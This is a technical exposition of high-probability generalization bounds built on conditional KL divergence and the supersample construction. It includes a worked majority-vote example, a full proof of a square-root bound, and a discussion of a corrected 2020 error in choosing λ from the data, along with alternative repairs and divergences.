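# High-probability generalization bounds from conditional KL divergence and their square-root rate

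## The learning problem and the two posteriors

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a machine-learning model does on new data than on its training data. Training error is easy to measure, but it usually underestimates the error on new data because the training procedure picked the model to suit the training examples. Classical bounds, which go back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, hold for every model in a class at the same time. They depend on how rich the class is, not on how an algorithm chooses a model from it. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, call them crude for modern algorithms.

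A second family of bounds depends on the algorithm. The main term measures how strongly the trained model depends on its particular training examples. In the version treated here, that term is the KL divergence, a distance-like quantity, between two probability distributions of the trained model. One distribution is conditioned on which examples the algorithm trained on, and the other averages over that choice.

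### Learning algorithms and their error

A training set S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n independent draws from an unknown distribution D. In classification, each example Zᵢ is an input and its label, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. A learning algorithm takes S and returns a trained model W, called a hypothesis. W may be millions of neural-network weights or just a single predicted label.

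Training is often random. A neural network, for example, typically starts from random weights and goes through its data in random order. The theory therefore describes an algorithm by a distribution P(W|S) over hypotheses for each possible training set S. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which P(W|S) puts all its probability on one hypothesis.

A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores hypothesis w on example z. The bounds assume that it takes values between 0 and 1. The commonest example is the classification error, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter, together with the difference between them:

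Training loss: L(w, S) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ)

Population loss: L(w, D) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], where Z is a fresh draw from D

Generalization error: gen(w, S) = L(w, D) − L(w, S)

We cannot compute the population loss because D is unknown. If a hypothesis is fixed before seeing any data, its training loss is an average of n independent terms and estimates the population loss with an error of order 1/√n. But W depends on S, so its training loss can be a poor estimate. For example, a learner that memorises every training example and guesses at random between two labels elsewhere has a training loss of 0, but its population loss is about 1/2 if fresh inputs rarely repeat old ones. If a learner ignores S, its training loss equals its population loss on average. Real algorithms lie between these extremes, so a bound needs a measure of how strongly W depends on S.

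### KL divergence and mutual information

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ log( P(W) / Q(W) ) ], with W drawn from P.

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat; one bit is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

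KL divergence is not a true distance, because the order of its arguments matters. Let P be the distribution of a coin that always lands heads and Q that of a fair coin. Then KL(P ‖ Q) = log 2, while KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, since Q gives probability 1/2 to tails, which P rules out.

The mutual information between two random quantities X and Y is an average of such divergences:

I(X; Y) = E[ KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y) ) ], averaged over X.

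Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent. With the training set as X and the hypothesis as Y, it becomes I(W; S), which Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe as capturing how sensitive the trained model is to the data. A small I(W; S) implies a small generalization error on average, but I(W; S) can be infinite even for algorithms that generalize well. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of a learner that returns the mean of n numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This learner shows no sign of overfitting, yet its mutual information with the data is unbounded because a single draw from a continuous distribution has infinite information content. An algorithm can reveal one such data point without harming generalization, but this is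 enough to make I(W; S) infinite and therefore useless.

### The supersample and the selector bits

Steinke and Zakynthinou's remedy is a thought experiment in three steps.

1. Draw n pairs of independent examples from D. These 2n examples are the supersample, Z̃.
2. Flip n fair coins, independently of the examples. The results are the selector bits U = (U₁, …, Uₙ). If Uᵢ = 0, the first example of pair i goes into the training set, and if Uᵢ = 1, the second one does.
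3. Run the learning algorithm on the n examples that the coins picked. The other n examples are the held-out half, for which much of the literature says "ghost sample".

The learning problem itself has not changed. S still consists of n independent draws from D, and W depends on Z̃ and U only through S. In proofs about the average error the held-out half is purely hypothetical, and nobody has to collect it. In bounds for one actual data set it enters the formula. Someone with 2n real examples could flip the coins in earnest, at the price of training on only half the data. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the letters: Steinke and Zakynthinou write S for the selector bits, whereas Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, use S for the training set and U for the bits.)

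The construction yields two distributions of the hypothesis. The conditional posterior, P(W|Z̃,U), is the distribution of W given the supersample and the bits. Since these two determine the training set, it is just P(W|S) under another name. The marginal posterior, P(W|Z̃), is the distribution of W for someone who has the supersample but not the bits. It is an equal mixture over the 2ⁿ training sets that the coins could have picked:

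P(W|Z̃) = 2⁻ⁿ · Σᵤ P(W|Z̃, U = u).

The conditional KL term is the divergence from the first to the second,

KL( P(W|Z̃,U) ‖ P(W|Z̃) ).

The conditional KL divergence depends on the supersample and the bits, so it varies from one draw of the data to the next. Its average over both is the conditional mutual information (CMI), I(W; U|Z̃).

"Posterior" here is a loose borrowing from Bayesian statistics and means only a distribution that may depend on the training data. Its counterpart is the prior Q, a reference distribution over hypotheses. In the supersample setting Q may depend on Z̃ in any way at all, as long as it does not depend on U. The marginal posterior meets that condition, and it is the best choice on average: Haghifam and colleagues state that no other prior gives a smaller expected KL divergence. The reason is a short identity. With the supersample fixed and the average running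 over the bits,

E[ KL( P(W|Z̃,U) ‖ Q ) ] = E[ KL( P(W|Z̃,U) ‖ P(W|Z̃) ) ] + KL( P(W|Z̃) ‖ Q ),

and the last term cannot be negative. Other priors are still worth having, because the marginal posterior is expensive to compute.

### Guessing which examples the algorithm trained on

Bayes' rule turns the ratio inside the conditional KL term around:

P(W|Z̃,U) / P(W|Z̃) = P(U|W,Z̃) / P(U) = 2ⁿ · P(U|W,Z̃).

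The left side compares two distributions of the model. The right side concerns an observer who has the full supersample and tries to infer the bits. Before the observer sees the model, all 2ⁿ bit strings are equally likely. The ratio is the factor by which seeing the model multiplies the probability of the true string, and the KL term is the average logarithm of that factor over the algorithm's own randomness.

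If the model reveals nothing about the bits, the factor is 1 and the KL term is 0. If it determines every bit, the factor is 2ⁿ and the KL term is n log 2, its largest possible value. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that an algorithm between these extremes, which reveals k of its examples and nothing about the rest, has a CMI of k bits. Plain mutual information, which can be infinite, measures how much of the data one could reconstruct from the model alone. CMI is always finite because it measures how well one could use the model to pick out the training example in each pair, and each pair can contribute at most one bit.

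Privacy researchers call this task a membership attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Haghifam and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any guess can be when information is scarce, to show that every such attacker must make errors when CMI is low.

If a model regularly had a much lower loss on its training examples than on the held-out half, an observer could often guess the bits correctly by picking the example with the lower loss in each pair. So when the bits are hard to guess, a large and systematic gap in loss between the two halves is impossible.

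### A majority vote over three labels

Suppose n = 3 and each example is only a label, 0 or 1. The learner outputs the majority label of its three training examples as its prediction for every example. Suppose the supersample drawn consists of the pairs (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1).

The third pair contributes a 1 for either outcome of its coin flip, so only the first two bits matter. Their four combinations are equally likely. The loss in the table is the classification error.

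| Bits for pairs 1 and 2 | Training labels | Output | Held-out labels | Training loss | Held-out loss | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 |

The learner is deterministic, so the conditional posterior puts probability 1 on the output in each row. The marginal posterior averages the four rows and gives output 0 probability 1/4 and output 1 probability 3/4. The KL term is therefore log(1 / (1/4)) = log 4 when the output is 0 and log(1 / (3/4)) = log(4/3) when it is 1. The average is

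(1/4) · 1.39 + (3/4) · 0.29 ≈ 0.56 nats,

or about 0.81 bits out of a possible three. This is the mutual information between output and bits for this one supersample. The CMI would average it over all supersamples as well.

The same numbers describe how well an observer can guess the bits from the output. Only the training labels 0, 0, 1 have a majority of zeros, so an output of 0 determines the first two bits, which is log 4 nats of information. An output of 1 rules out one of the four combinations and leaves the other three equally likely, so the probability of the true one rises by a factor of 4/3. Neither output gives any information about the third bit, because the two labels in the third pair are identical. An observer guesses the first two bits correctly with probability 1/4 without the output and 1/2 with it.

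In the last row, the gap between held-out and training loss is 2/3, as large as in the first row, but the KL term is only 0.29 nats. The learner happened to receive three identical labels, and its output revealed little about the training data. So the KL term does not predict the gap in a single outcome. A high-probability bound accounts for such unlucky samples with a separate confidence term, which grows as the permitted probability of failure shrinks.

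### Three kinds of guarantee

The data are random and so, in general, is the algorithm. Bounds differ in which of these sources of chance they average over.

An average bound limits the expected generalization error, where the expectation is over both the data and the algorithm's randomness. Its information quantity is the CMI (or, without a supersample, I(W; S)). Such bounds are the easiest to prove, but they describe only the average over many training runs, each on fresh data. In the majority-vote example, the gap is either 0 or 2/3 in each of the four rows, and the average is 1/3.

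A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, where the confidence level δ is the maximum probability that the bound fails. The bound limits the error averaged over the posterior P(W|S), so it suits someone who has one data set and draws a new hypothesis from P(W|S) for each prediction. Its conditional KL term uses the actual data set and is not averaged over data sets.

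A single-draw bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and one draw of W. This matches ordinary practice in deep learning, where an engineer trains a network once and keeps it. The bound replaces the KL term with the log-ratio log( P(W|Z̃,U) / P(W|Z̃) ) evaluated at the drawn W. The KL term is the average of this log-ratio over W drawn from P(W|Z̃,U). For a deterministic algorithm, such as the majority vote, the PAC-Bayes and single-draw errors are equal because the data determine W.

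Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) note in their monograph *Generalization Bounds* that a single-draw bound concerns only one particular algorithm, whereas many PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior hold for all posteriors at once. They also note that terminology varies. Some authors call average bounds "MAC-Bayesian", with "mean" replacing "probably", and call single-draw bounds "pointwise" or "de-randomized". Hellström and Durisi reserve "high-probability" for bounds that grow no faster than log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, which excludes bounds that grow like 1/δ.

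### Where the pieces came from

PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s, when John Shawe-Taylor and David McAllester did early work on them. McAllester's 1999 bound already had a KL divergence and a logarithmic confidence term under a square root. Information-theoretic bounds started separately. Daniel Russo and James Zou in 2016, and Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky in 2017, treated the learning algorithm as a noisy channel from data to hypothesis and bounded the average error in terms of I(W; S). In 2020, the supersample construction replaced I(W; S) with a quantity that is always finite.

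Conditioning on a second sample predates 2020, however. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used ghost samples from the start. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, credit Jean-Yves Audibert's 2004 thesis and Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph with priors that depend on a supersample but not on which half is the training sample. Neither author connected these priors to conditional mutual information. Hellström and Durisi combined the two approaches when they proved PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds in the supersample setting.

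*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) obtains tighter average bounds in some examples by conditioning on less than the whole supersample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) extends the selector idea to data that arrive one step at a time. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) derives supersample bounds from new inequalities for passing from one distribution to another.

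### The shape of the bound

In the form that Hellström and colleagues give, with the marginal posterior as the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the selector bits,

E[ L(W, held-out half) − L(W, S) ] ≤ √( (2/(n−1)) · ( KL( P(W|Z̃,U) ‖ P(W|Z̃) ) + log(√n/δ) ) ),

where the expectation on the left is over W drawn from the conditional posterior.

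The 2020 version by Hellström and Durisi has n in place of n − 1 and log(1/δ) in place of log(√n/δ). Its proof tunes a free parameter to the data, but the underlying inequality holds only when that parameter is fixed in advance. The slightly larger terms with n − 1 and log(√n/δ) avoid this problem.

The left side compares the training loss with the loss on the held-out half rather than with the population loss. The held-out examples were not used in training, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. A further term of order 1/√n accounts for the difference between the estimate and the population loss.

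The bound is vacuous for the three-label example, because with δ = 0.05 and an output of 0 the right side is about 2.2, while the gap between two losses in [0,1] is at most 1. With n = 10,000, a KL term of 100 nats and the same δ, the right side is about 0.15. If the KL term were zero, the confidence term alone would give about 0.04.

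## Deriving the bound from the KL term

If someone picks a hypothesis without looking at the selector bits, the gap between its losses on the two halves of the supersample is random noise, and elementary probability limits how large that noise is likely to be. A trained model depends on the bits, so this limit does not directly apply to it. The proof extends the limit to trained models by loosening it by an amount that depends on the KL divergence.

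Below, Q is any prior, so it may depend on the supersample Z̃ but not on the bits U. P is short for the conditional posterior P(W|Z̃,U), and gap(W) is the loss of W on the held-out half minus its training loss. All losses lie between 0 and 1. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the bits,

| E[gap(W)] | ≤ √( (2·KL(P ‖ Q) + 2·log(√n/δ)) / (n − 1) ), with W drawn from P.

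With the marginal posterior as Q, this is the bound from the end of the previous section.

### The gap as a sum of coin flips

Fix a supersample and a hypothesis w. For pair i, let dᵢ(w) be the loss of w on the second example minus its loss on the first. If Uᵢ = 0, the first example is in the training set, and the pair adds dᵢ(w) to the sum of held-out minus training losses. If Uᵢ = 1, it adds −dᵢ(w). So

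gap(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ±dᵢ(w), with a plus sign where Uᵢ = 0 and a minus sign where Uᵢ = 1.

Flipping every bit reverses the sign of gap(w). A bit string and its complement are equally likely, so the mean of gap(w) over fresh bits is zero.

This step requires fair coins. If each coin picked the first example with probability 0.6, the mean would be 0.2 times the average of the dᵢ(w). The step also requires w to be independent of the bits, a condition that training violates. In the three-label example from the previous section, the pairs are (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1). The constant prediction 0 has gaps of 2/3, 0, 0 and −2/3 over the four combinations of the first two bits, so its mean gap is zero. The majority-vote learner's prediction changes with the bits, and its mean gap is 1/3.

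The next step limits the size of the noise. For any real number λ, the mean of exp(λ·gap(w)) over the bits is a product of n factors, one per pair, because the bits are independent. The factor for pair i is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ with x = λdᵢ(w)/n. That average is at most exp(x²/2), as a term-by-term comparison of the two power series shows. Since |dᵢ(w)| ≤ 1, multiplying the n factors gives

E[exp(λ·gap(w))] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)) for every λ.

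A quantity with this property is sub-Gaussian: its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable, here one with variance 1/n.

Without independence, the product would not factor. If a single coin decided all n pairs, the gap would be plus or minus the average of the dᵢ(w), and it would not shrink as n grows. Boundedness matters too, since one very large loss could dominate the exponential. Hellström and Durisi give a version for unbounded losses, which assumes that the difference in loss within a pair is at most some function of the two examples that is the same for all hypotheses. The mean square of that function replaces 1 in the inequality. They add that this mean square can be shown to be finite only in very specific cases.

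The terms dᵢ(w) range over [−1,1], an interval twice as wide as the range of the loss. The bound therefore has the factor 2/(n−1) under the square root, whereas McAllester's bound, which uses no supersample, has 1/(2n). For the same KL term, comparing two noisy halves gives a bound about twice as large as comparing one noisy half with the exact population loss.

### From the gap to its square

The proof needs one more fact about a fixed w:

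E[exp((n−1)·gap(w)²/2)] ≤ √n.

Hellström and colleagues list the general form among their standard tools and take it from a textbook by Martin Wainwright. It has a short proof. Let N be a standard normal variable, independent of the bits. The mean of exp(tN) over N is exp(t²/2) for any t. With t = √a·gap(w), this gives

exp(a·gap(w)²/2) = E[exp(√a·N·gap(w))], averaged over N.

With N held fixed, the average over the bits is at most exp(a·N²/(2n)), by the sub-Gaussian inequality with λ = √a·N. Averaging this bound over N gives 1/√(1 − a/n) for a < n, which equals √n when a = n − 1.

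The factor 2/(n − 1) and the log √n term both come from choosing a = n − 1. Setting a = n would give the factor 2/n, but 1/√(1 − a/n) would then be infinite. For a normal variable with variance 1/n the calculation holds with equality, so the mean really is infinite. For coin flips the mean at a = n is finite, because the gap cannot exceed 1, but it still grows with n. Choosing a = n − 1 instead barely changes the factor and adds log √n nats inside the square root. Other choices also work. With n = 10,000, a = 0.99n replaces log √n ≈ 4.6 nats by log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats and makes the factor 1% larger. The value of a must be fixed before seeing the data, but the bound depends on it only weakly.

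In the three-label example, (n−1)/2 equals 1. For either constant prediction, the mean of exp(gap²) over the bits is about 1.28, below √3 ≈ 1.73.

### From the prior to the posterior

So far w has been a fixed hypothesis. Now draw W from Q and define

X = E[exp((n−1)·gap(W)²/2)], with W drawn from Q.

X depends on the supersample and on the bits. Since Q does not depend on the bits, one can average over the bits before averaging over W, and the inequality for a fixed hypothesis gives E[X] ≤ √n. The proof uses the condition on the prior only here, but the condition is necessary. If the prior could depend on the bits, it could equal P. The KL term would then be zero for every algorithm, and the theorem would imply that no algorithm overfits by more than the confidence term, which is false for any learner that memorises its data.

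The trained model comes from P, not from Q. To get from one to the other, the proof uses an inequality named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function f of the hypothesis with a finite exponential mean under Q,

E[f(W)] under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log( E[exp(f(W))] under Q ).

Hellström and colleagues prove it in two lines. Let G be the distribution that reweights Q in proportion to exp(f). Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

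KL(P ‖ G) = KL(P ‖ Q) + log( E[exp(f(W))] under Q ) − ( E[f(W)] under P ).

The inequality follows because KL divergence is never negative. Equality holds when P = G, so no smaller function of P and Q could replace the KL term for every f.

The inequality requires P to assign zero probability to any set of hypotheses that has zero probability under Q. The marginal posterior satisfies this condition when used as Q, because it is a mixture that contains P with weight 2⁻ⁿ. With another prior the condition can fail, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the bound vacuous.

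The proof worked with exponential means earlier because the right-hand side contains an exponential. A bound on only the variance of the gap under Q would not control this term.

### From a mean to a probability

Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random variable exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. X is nonnegative and its mean is at most √n, so with probability at least 1 − δ we have X ≤ √n/δ. Apply Donsker–Varadhan with f(W) = (n−1)·gap(W)²/2 on this event:

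((n−1)/2) · E[gap(W)²] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log X ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(√n/δ), with W drawn from P.

By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (E[gap(W)])² ≤ E[gap(W)²]. Dividing by (n−1)/2 and taking the square root completes the proof.

Jensen's inequality discards some information. The line before it bounds the mean square of the gap over the posterior, which also limits how much posterior probability can lie on hypotheses with a large gap. If the right side of the final bound is 0.15, at most a quarter of that probability can lie on hypotheses with a gap of 0.30 or more in either direction. This is useful for someone who plans to draw one network and keep it. The proof of a proper single-draw bound instead applies Markov's inequality to the data and W jointly.

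So far, the theorem applies only to the held-out half. Extending it to the population loss requires applying a tail inequality once more and using part of δ, which the next section accounts for.

### One event for every posterior

The event X ≤ √n/δ depends on the supersample, the bits and the prior Q, but not on the posterior P. When it occurs, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for every P that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

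This means someone can fix Q, look at the training data, try several training methods, compute the right side of the bound for each and keep the method with the smallest value, all without changing δ. They can also choose the posterior P to make the bound small. For a given λ, the posterior that minimises the training loss plus KL(P ‖ Q)/λ is the Gibbs distribution, which reweights Q in proportion to exp(−λ · training loss).

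When Q is the marginal posterior, it depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm changes, the old Q is still a valid prior and the guarantee still covers the new posterior, but the KL term is no longer the conditional KL term of the algorithm in use and may be much larger. To exploit the freedom in P, one would normally build Q from the supersample without tying it to one training method.

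### Why the best λ cannot come from the data

The original proof of 2020 did not square the gap. It started from the sub-Gaussian inequality, with its free parameter λ, and applied the same change of distribution, Jensen's inequality and Markov's inequality. For any given λ this shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

λ²/(2n) − λ·E[gap(W)] + KL(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ) ≥ 0, with W drawn from P.

This much is correct. As a function of λ the left side is a parabola. Hellström and Durisi treated it as nonnegative for every λ. Such a parabola has at most one root, so its discriminant cannot be positive, and that gives

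(E[gap(W)])² ≤ (2/n)·(KL(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ)).

The order of "for every λ" and "with probability at least 1 − δ" matters because the inequality can fail on different data for different values of λ. For each λ, the data on which it fails have probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the failure sets for twenty values of λ could in principle cover all possible data. The discriminant argument amounts to evaluating the parabola at its lowest point, λ = n·E[gap(W)], which depends on the data and is the value at which the inequality is most likely to fail.

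The problem also appears in the exponential means. Suppose the gap is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For each fixed λ, exp(λ·gap − λ²/(2n)) has mean 1, so Markov's inequality applies. If λ can depend on the data, the largest value of this expression is exp(n·gap²/2), which has an infinite mean, so Markov's inequality gives no bound. The same infinite mean rules out a = n in the squaring step.

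The parabola argument is valid for the average bound in the same paper because the expectation there is also over the data. The inequality is therefore deterministic and holds for all λ simultaneously.

In *Corrections to “Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density”*, Hellström and Durisi acknowledge that their inequality holds for a fixed λ, whereas the bound needs it to hold uniformly over all real λ. They replace four data-dependent bounds, two for ordinary training sets and two for the supersample, with versions containing n − 1 and log(√n/δ). The PAC-Bayes version for the supersample is the theorem proved above, with the marginal posterior as Q. The 2025 monograph by Hellström and colleagues states the bound in the same form. Hellström and Durisi withdraw their 2020 proof but give no example in which the inequality fails.

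The data-independent bounds in the 2020 paper hold exactly as stated, and only the order of the steps in their proof has to change. These bounds replace the random KL term with a constant, such as a moment of the KL term divided by a power of δ, so one can compute the best λ before drawing any data.

The notice also strengthens an assumption, now requiring the joint distribution of W, the supersample and the bits to have the same support as the version in which W is independent of the bits. The majority-vote learner violates this because it never outputs 1 when both bits are 0, although the marginal posterior gives that output probability 3/4. The Donsker–Varadhan proof does not need the stronger assumption, so the PAC-Bayes bound also covers such deterministic learners.

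This mistake is common. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) call the data-dependent choice of λ a known, ongoing problem in the PAC-Bayes literature. They also find the mistake in work by Guedj and Pujol on losses with sub-Gaussian tails, and credit Banerjee and Montúfar with pointing it out in 2021.

### Three valid repairs

The repair in the correction notice is to square the gap, which amounts to averaging over λ instead of choosing it. The auxiliary normal variable in the proof acts as a random λ with variance n − 1, and spreading the weight over all its values adds a log √n term. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. The result holds for positive and negative gaps at once.

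A second option is to choose a list of m values of λ before seeing the data, give each an equal share of δ, and use whichever turns out best. By the union bound, the chance that the bound fails for any of them is at most δ, and the union bound adds log m inside the bound. Using a λ that differs from the best one by a factor c multiplies the bound by (c + 1/c)/2, so a factor of 1.65 increases it by only 13%. If each value in the list is about e times the previous one, some value is always within that factor of the best λ, provided the best λ lies in the list's range. The length of such a list grows with log n, so the log m term grows only like log log n.

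Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues split up the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ. They sort data sets by the size of the KL term, rounded up to a whole number k between 1 and n, and choose the best λ for each k in advance. Data sets with a KL term above n can be ignored because the bound is vacuous for them. This method adds log(en), more than the log √n added by squaring, but it also works for losses whose tails are too heavy for squaring, and it does not require a formula for the best λ. A refinement gives outcomes with a large KL term smaller shares of δ and needs no cut-off. It replaces KL + log(1/δ) with 1.1·KL + log(10eπ²/δ), which does not depend on n. The added constant is about 5.6 nats, so the refined bound is tighter than the one from squaring only when n exceeds roughly 72,000 and the KL term is close to zero. They prove these results for ordinary training sets, but the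 argument uses only the inequality for fixed λ, so it carries over to the supersample.

The oldest remedy is to fix a single λ beforehand, as Catoni does in his 2007 monograph. In the supersample setting, solving the inequality for the gap gives

E[gap(W)] ≤ λ/(2n) + (KL(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ))/λ, with W drawn from P.

There is no extra logarithm, but the bound is good only if the KL term turns out close to the value for which one chose λ. Catoni's own bound compares population and training loss directly. For a loss between 0 and 1, a prior that is independent of S and a λ > 0 chosen in advance, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

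E[L(W, D)] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −λ·E[L(W, S)]/n − (KL(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that holds simultaneously for all λ > 0. Its extra term is the logarithm of a quantity between √n and 2 + √(2n), so being able to pick λ afterwards loosens the bound about as much here as it does with squaring.

The table compares the repairs for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The list contains λ = 500, 1,400, 3,800 and 10,000. The fixed value of 1,400 is close to the best choice when the KL term is 100 nats. The second column gives the 2020 formula for reference.

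| KL term (nats) | 2020 formula (proof invalid) | Squaring | List of four λ values | λ fixed at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.454 | 0.786 |

At 100 nats the 2020 error hardly changes the numbers, and any valid correction works. The corrections give noticeably different bounds when the KL term is tiny, because the logarithms then dominate, and when a fixed λ was based on a wrong guess of the KL term. The last two columns bound the gap only from above. A two-sided bound would also need negative values of λ, which adds log 2 to the KL term. Squaring is a sensible default because it needs no guess about the KL term and loses little anywhere in the table.

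### Replacing the KL divergence

Only the Donsker–Varadhan step produces a KL divergence. The coin-flip argument before it would work equally well with another inequality for passing from Q to P, which is useful when the KL term is infinite or far too large, or when the exponential moment under Q does not exist.

Hellström and colleagues describe a general recipe for f-divergences, a family that averages a convex function f of the ratio P/Q and includes KL as the case f(x) = x log x. Applied to KL, however, the general recipe gives a weaker inequality than Donsker–Varadhan. Its value lies in the other members of the family. The χ² divergence, the variance under Q of the ratio P/Q, is the easiest to work out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

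E[gap(W)²] under P ≤ √( (1 + χ²(P ‖ Q)) · E[gap(W)⁴] under Q ).

For a fixed hypothesis the fourth power of the gap has a mean of at most 3/n² over the bits. Markov's inequality and Jensen's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| E[gap(W)] | ≤ ( 3·(1 + χ²(P ‖ Q))/δ )^(1/4) / √n, with W drawn from P.

The proof of the χ² bound uses four moments and no exponentials, so it can be adapted to heavy-tailed losses. When P = Q, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.028, smaller than the KL bound's 0.039. But it depends polynomially on δ, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 0.42, compared with 0.06 for the KL bound. The χ² divergence can also be much larger than the KL divergence, because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²). A posterior with a KL term of 100 nats has a χ² divergence of at least e¹⁰⁰ − 1, which makes the bound useless.

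The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite even when P gives probability to hypotheses that have zero probability under Q, for example when P is a single network and Q is a continuous distribution. However, the function whose mean one transfers must not change between two hypotheses by more than the distance between them. Viallard and colleagues studied bounds of this type in 2024.

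Both alternatives apply more widely but have a worse dependence on something else. In 2024, Kuzborskij and colleagues proved a high-probability bound that uses a different divergence and is strictly tighter than the KL bound in the KL bound's own setting. A small calculation shows why such an improvement is plausible. Suppose an algorithm draws W from Q with probability 0.99, ignoring the bits. In the remaining 1% of runs it trains hard, and its output then has a KL divergence of 5,000 nats from Q. The KL divergence of the mixture is about 50 nats. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the KL bound on the average gap is 0.107. But the bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it applies to the two kinds of run separately. The runs that ignore the bits have an average gap of at most 0.039, and the hard-trained ones have a gap of at most 1 because the loss cannot exceed 1. The weighted average is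 at most 0.99 × 0.039 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.049. This is less than half the KL bound for the whole mixture, because the KL divergence gives too much weight to rare but extreme dependence on the data.

Another line of work bounds the probability of a large gap directly. Let p be the probability that |gap(W)| exceeds a threshold t for the trained model, and q the same probability when W comes from Q independently of the bits. By the data-processing inequality, reducing an outcome to a yes-or-no question cannot increase an f-divergence, so the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters p and q is at most the divergence between the full distributions. Since q is exponentially small in n·t², a limit on the full divergence forces p to be small as well, to a degree that depends on f. With KL, the failure probability enters the bound as 1/δ. Rényi divergences of order above 1, which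 weight large ratios of P to Q more heavily, reduce this to log(1/δ), but they are larger than KL. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) builds on inequalities of this family.

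## Confidence terms and the union bound

The bound in the previous section's theorem fails with probability at most δ, and it compares the training loss only with the loss on the held-out half. A guarantee about new data needs a second inequality, which can also fail. Dividing δ between the two inequalities keeps the total probability of failure at most δ. Dividing δ among many hypotheses similarly allows for a choice among them, and the KL divergence term in the bound accounts for that choice.

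### Dividing δ among several inequalities

For any events A₁, …, Aₘ,

P(A₁ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₘ).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of a list of events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. An outcome that lies in several of the events counts once toward the probability of the union and several times toward the sum, so the sum cannot be smaller. The events need not be independent, and the list may be countably infinite.

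To make m inequalities all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, we can choose, before seeing the data, shares δ₁, …, δₘ that add up to δ, and apply the i-th inequality with failure probability at most δᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is then at most δ.

An inequality weakens when it gets a smaller share of δ. If the confidence level enters as log(1/δ), a share of δ/m adds log m to that term, which is 0.7 nats for two inequalities, 4.6 for a hundred and 13.8 for a million. Bounds that depend on a power of 1/δ weaken far more. The χ² bound in the previous section grows like (1/δ)^(1/4), so dividing δ among a hundred events would multiply it by 3.2. Replacing the KL term by its average over data sets causes the same problem, as a later section explains.

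The union bound is nearly tight when failures are rare and independent. If two independent inequalities each fail with probability 0.025, the chance of at least one failure is 0.0494, and the union bound gives 0.05. The bound is loose when failures coincide. If a hundred inequalities always fail together, each could use the whole of δ, so the 4.6 nats that splitting δ equally adds to the confidence term are unnecessary.

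### From the held-out half to new data

Let ε(δ) be any bound on |E[gap(W)]| that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where W comes from the conditional posterior. Theorem 3 in the 2020 paper by Hellström and Durisi turns it into a bound on the generalization error. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the selector bits,

| E[gen(W, S)] | ≤ ε(δ/2) + √( log(4/δ) / (2n) ).

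The main term now uses δ/2, and the second term is the held-out correction. For losses between a and b, the correction is b − a times as large.

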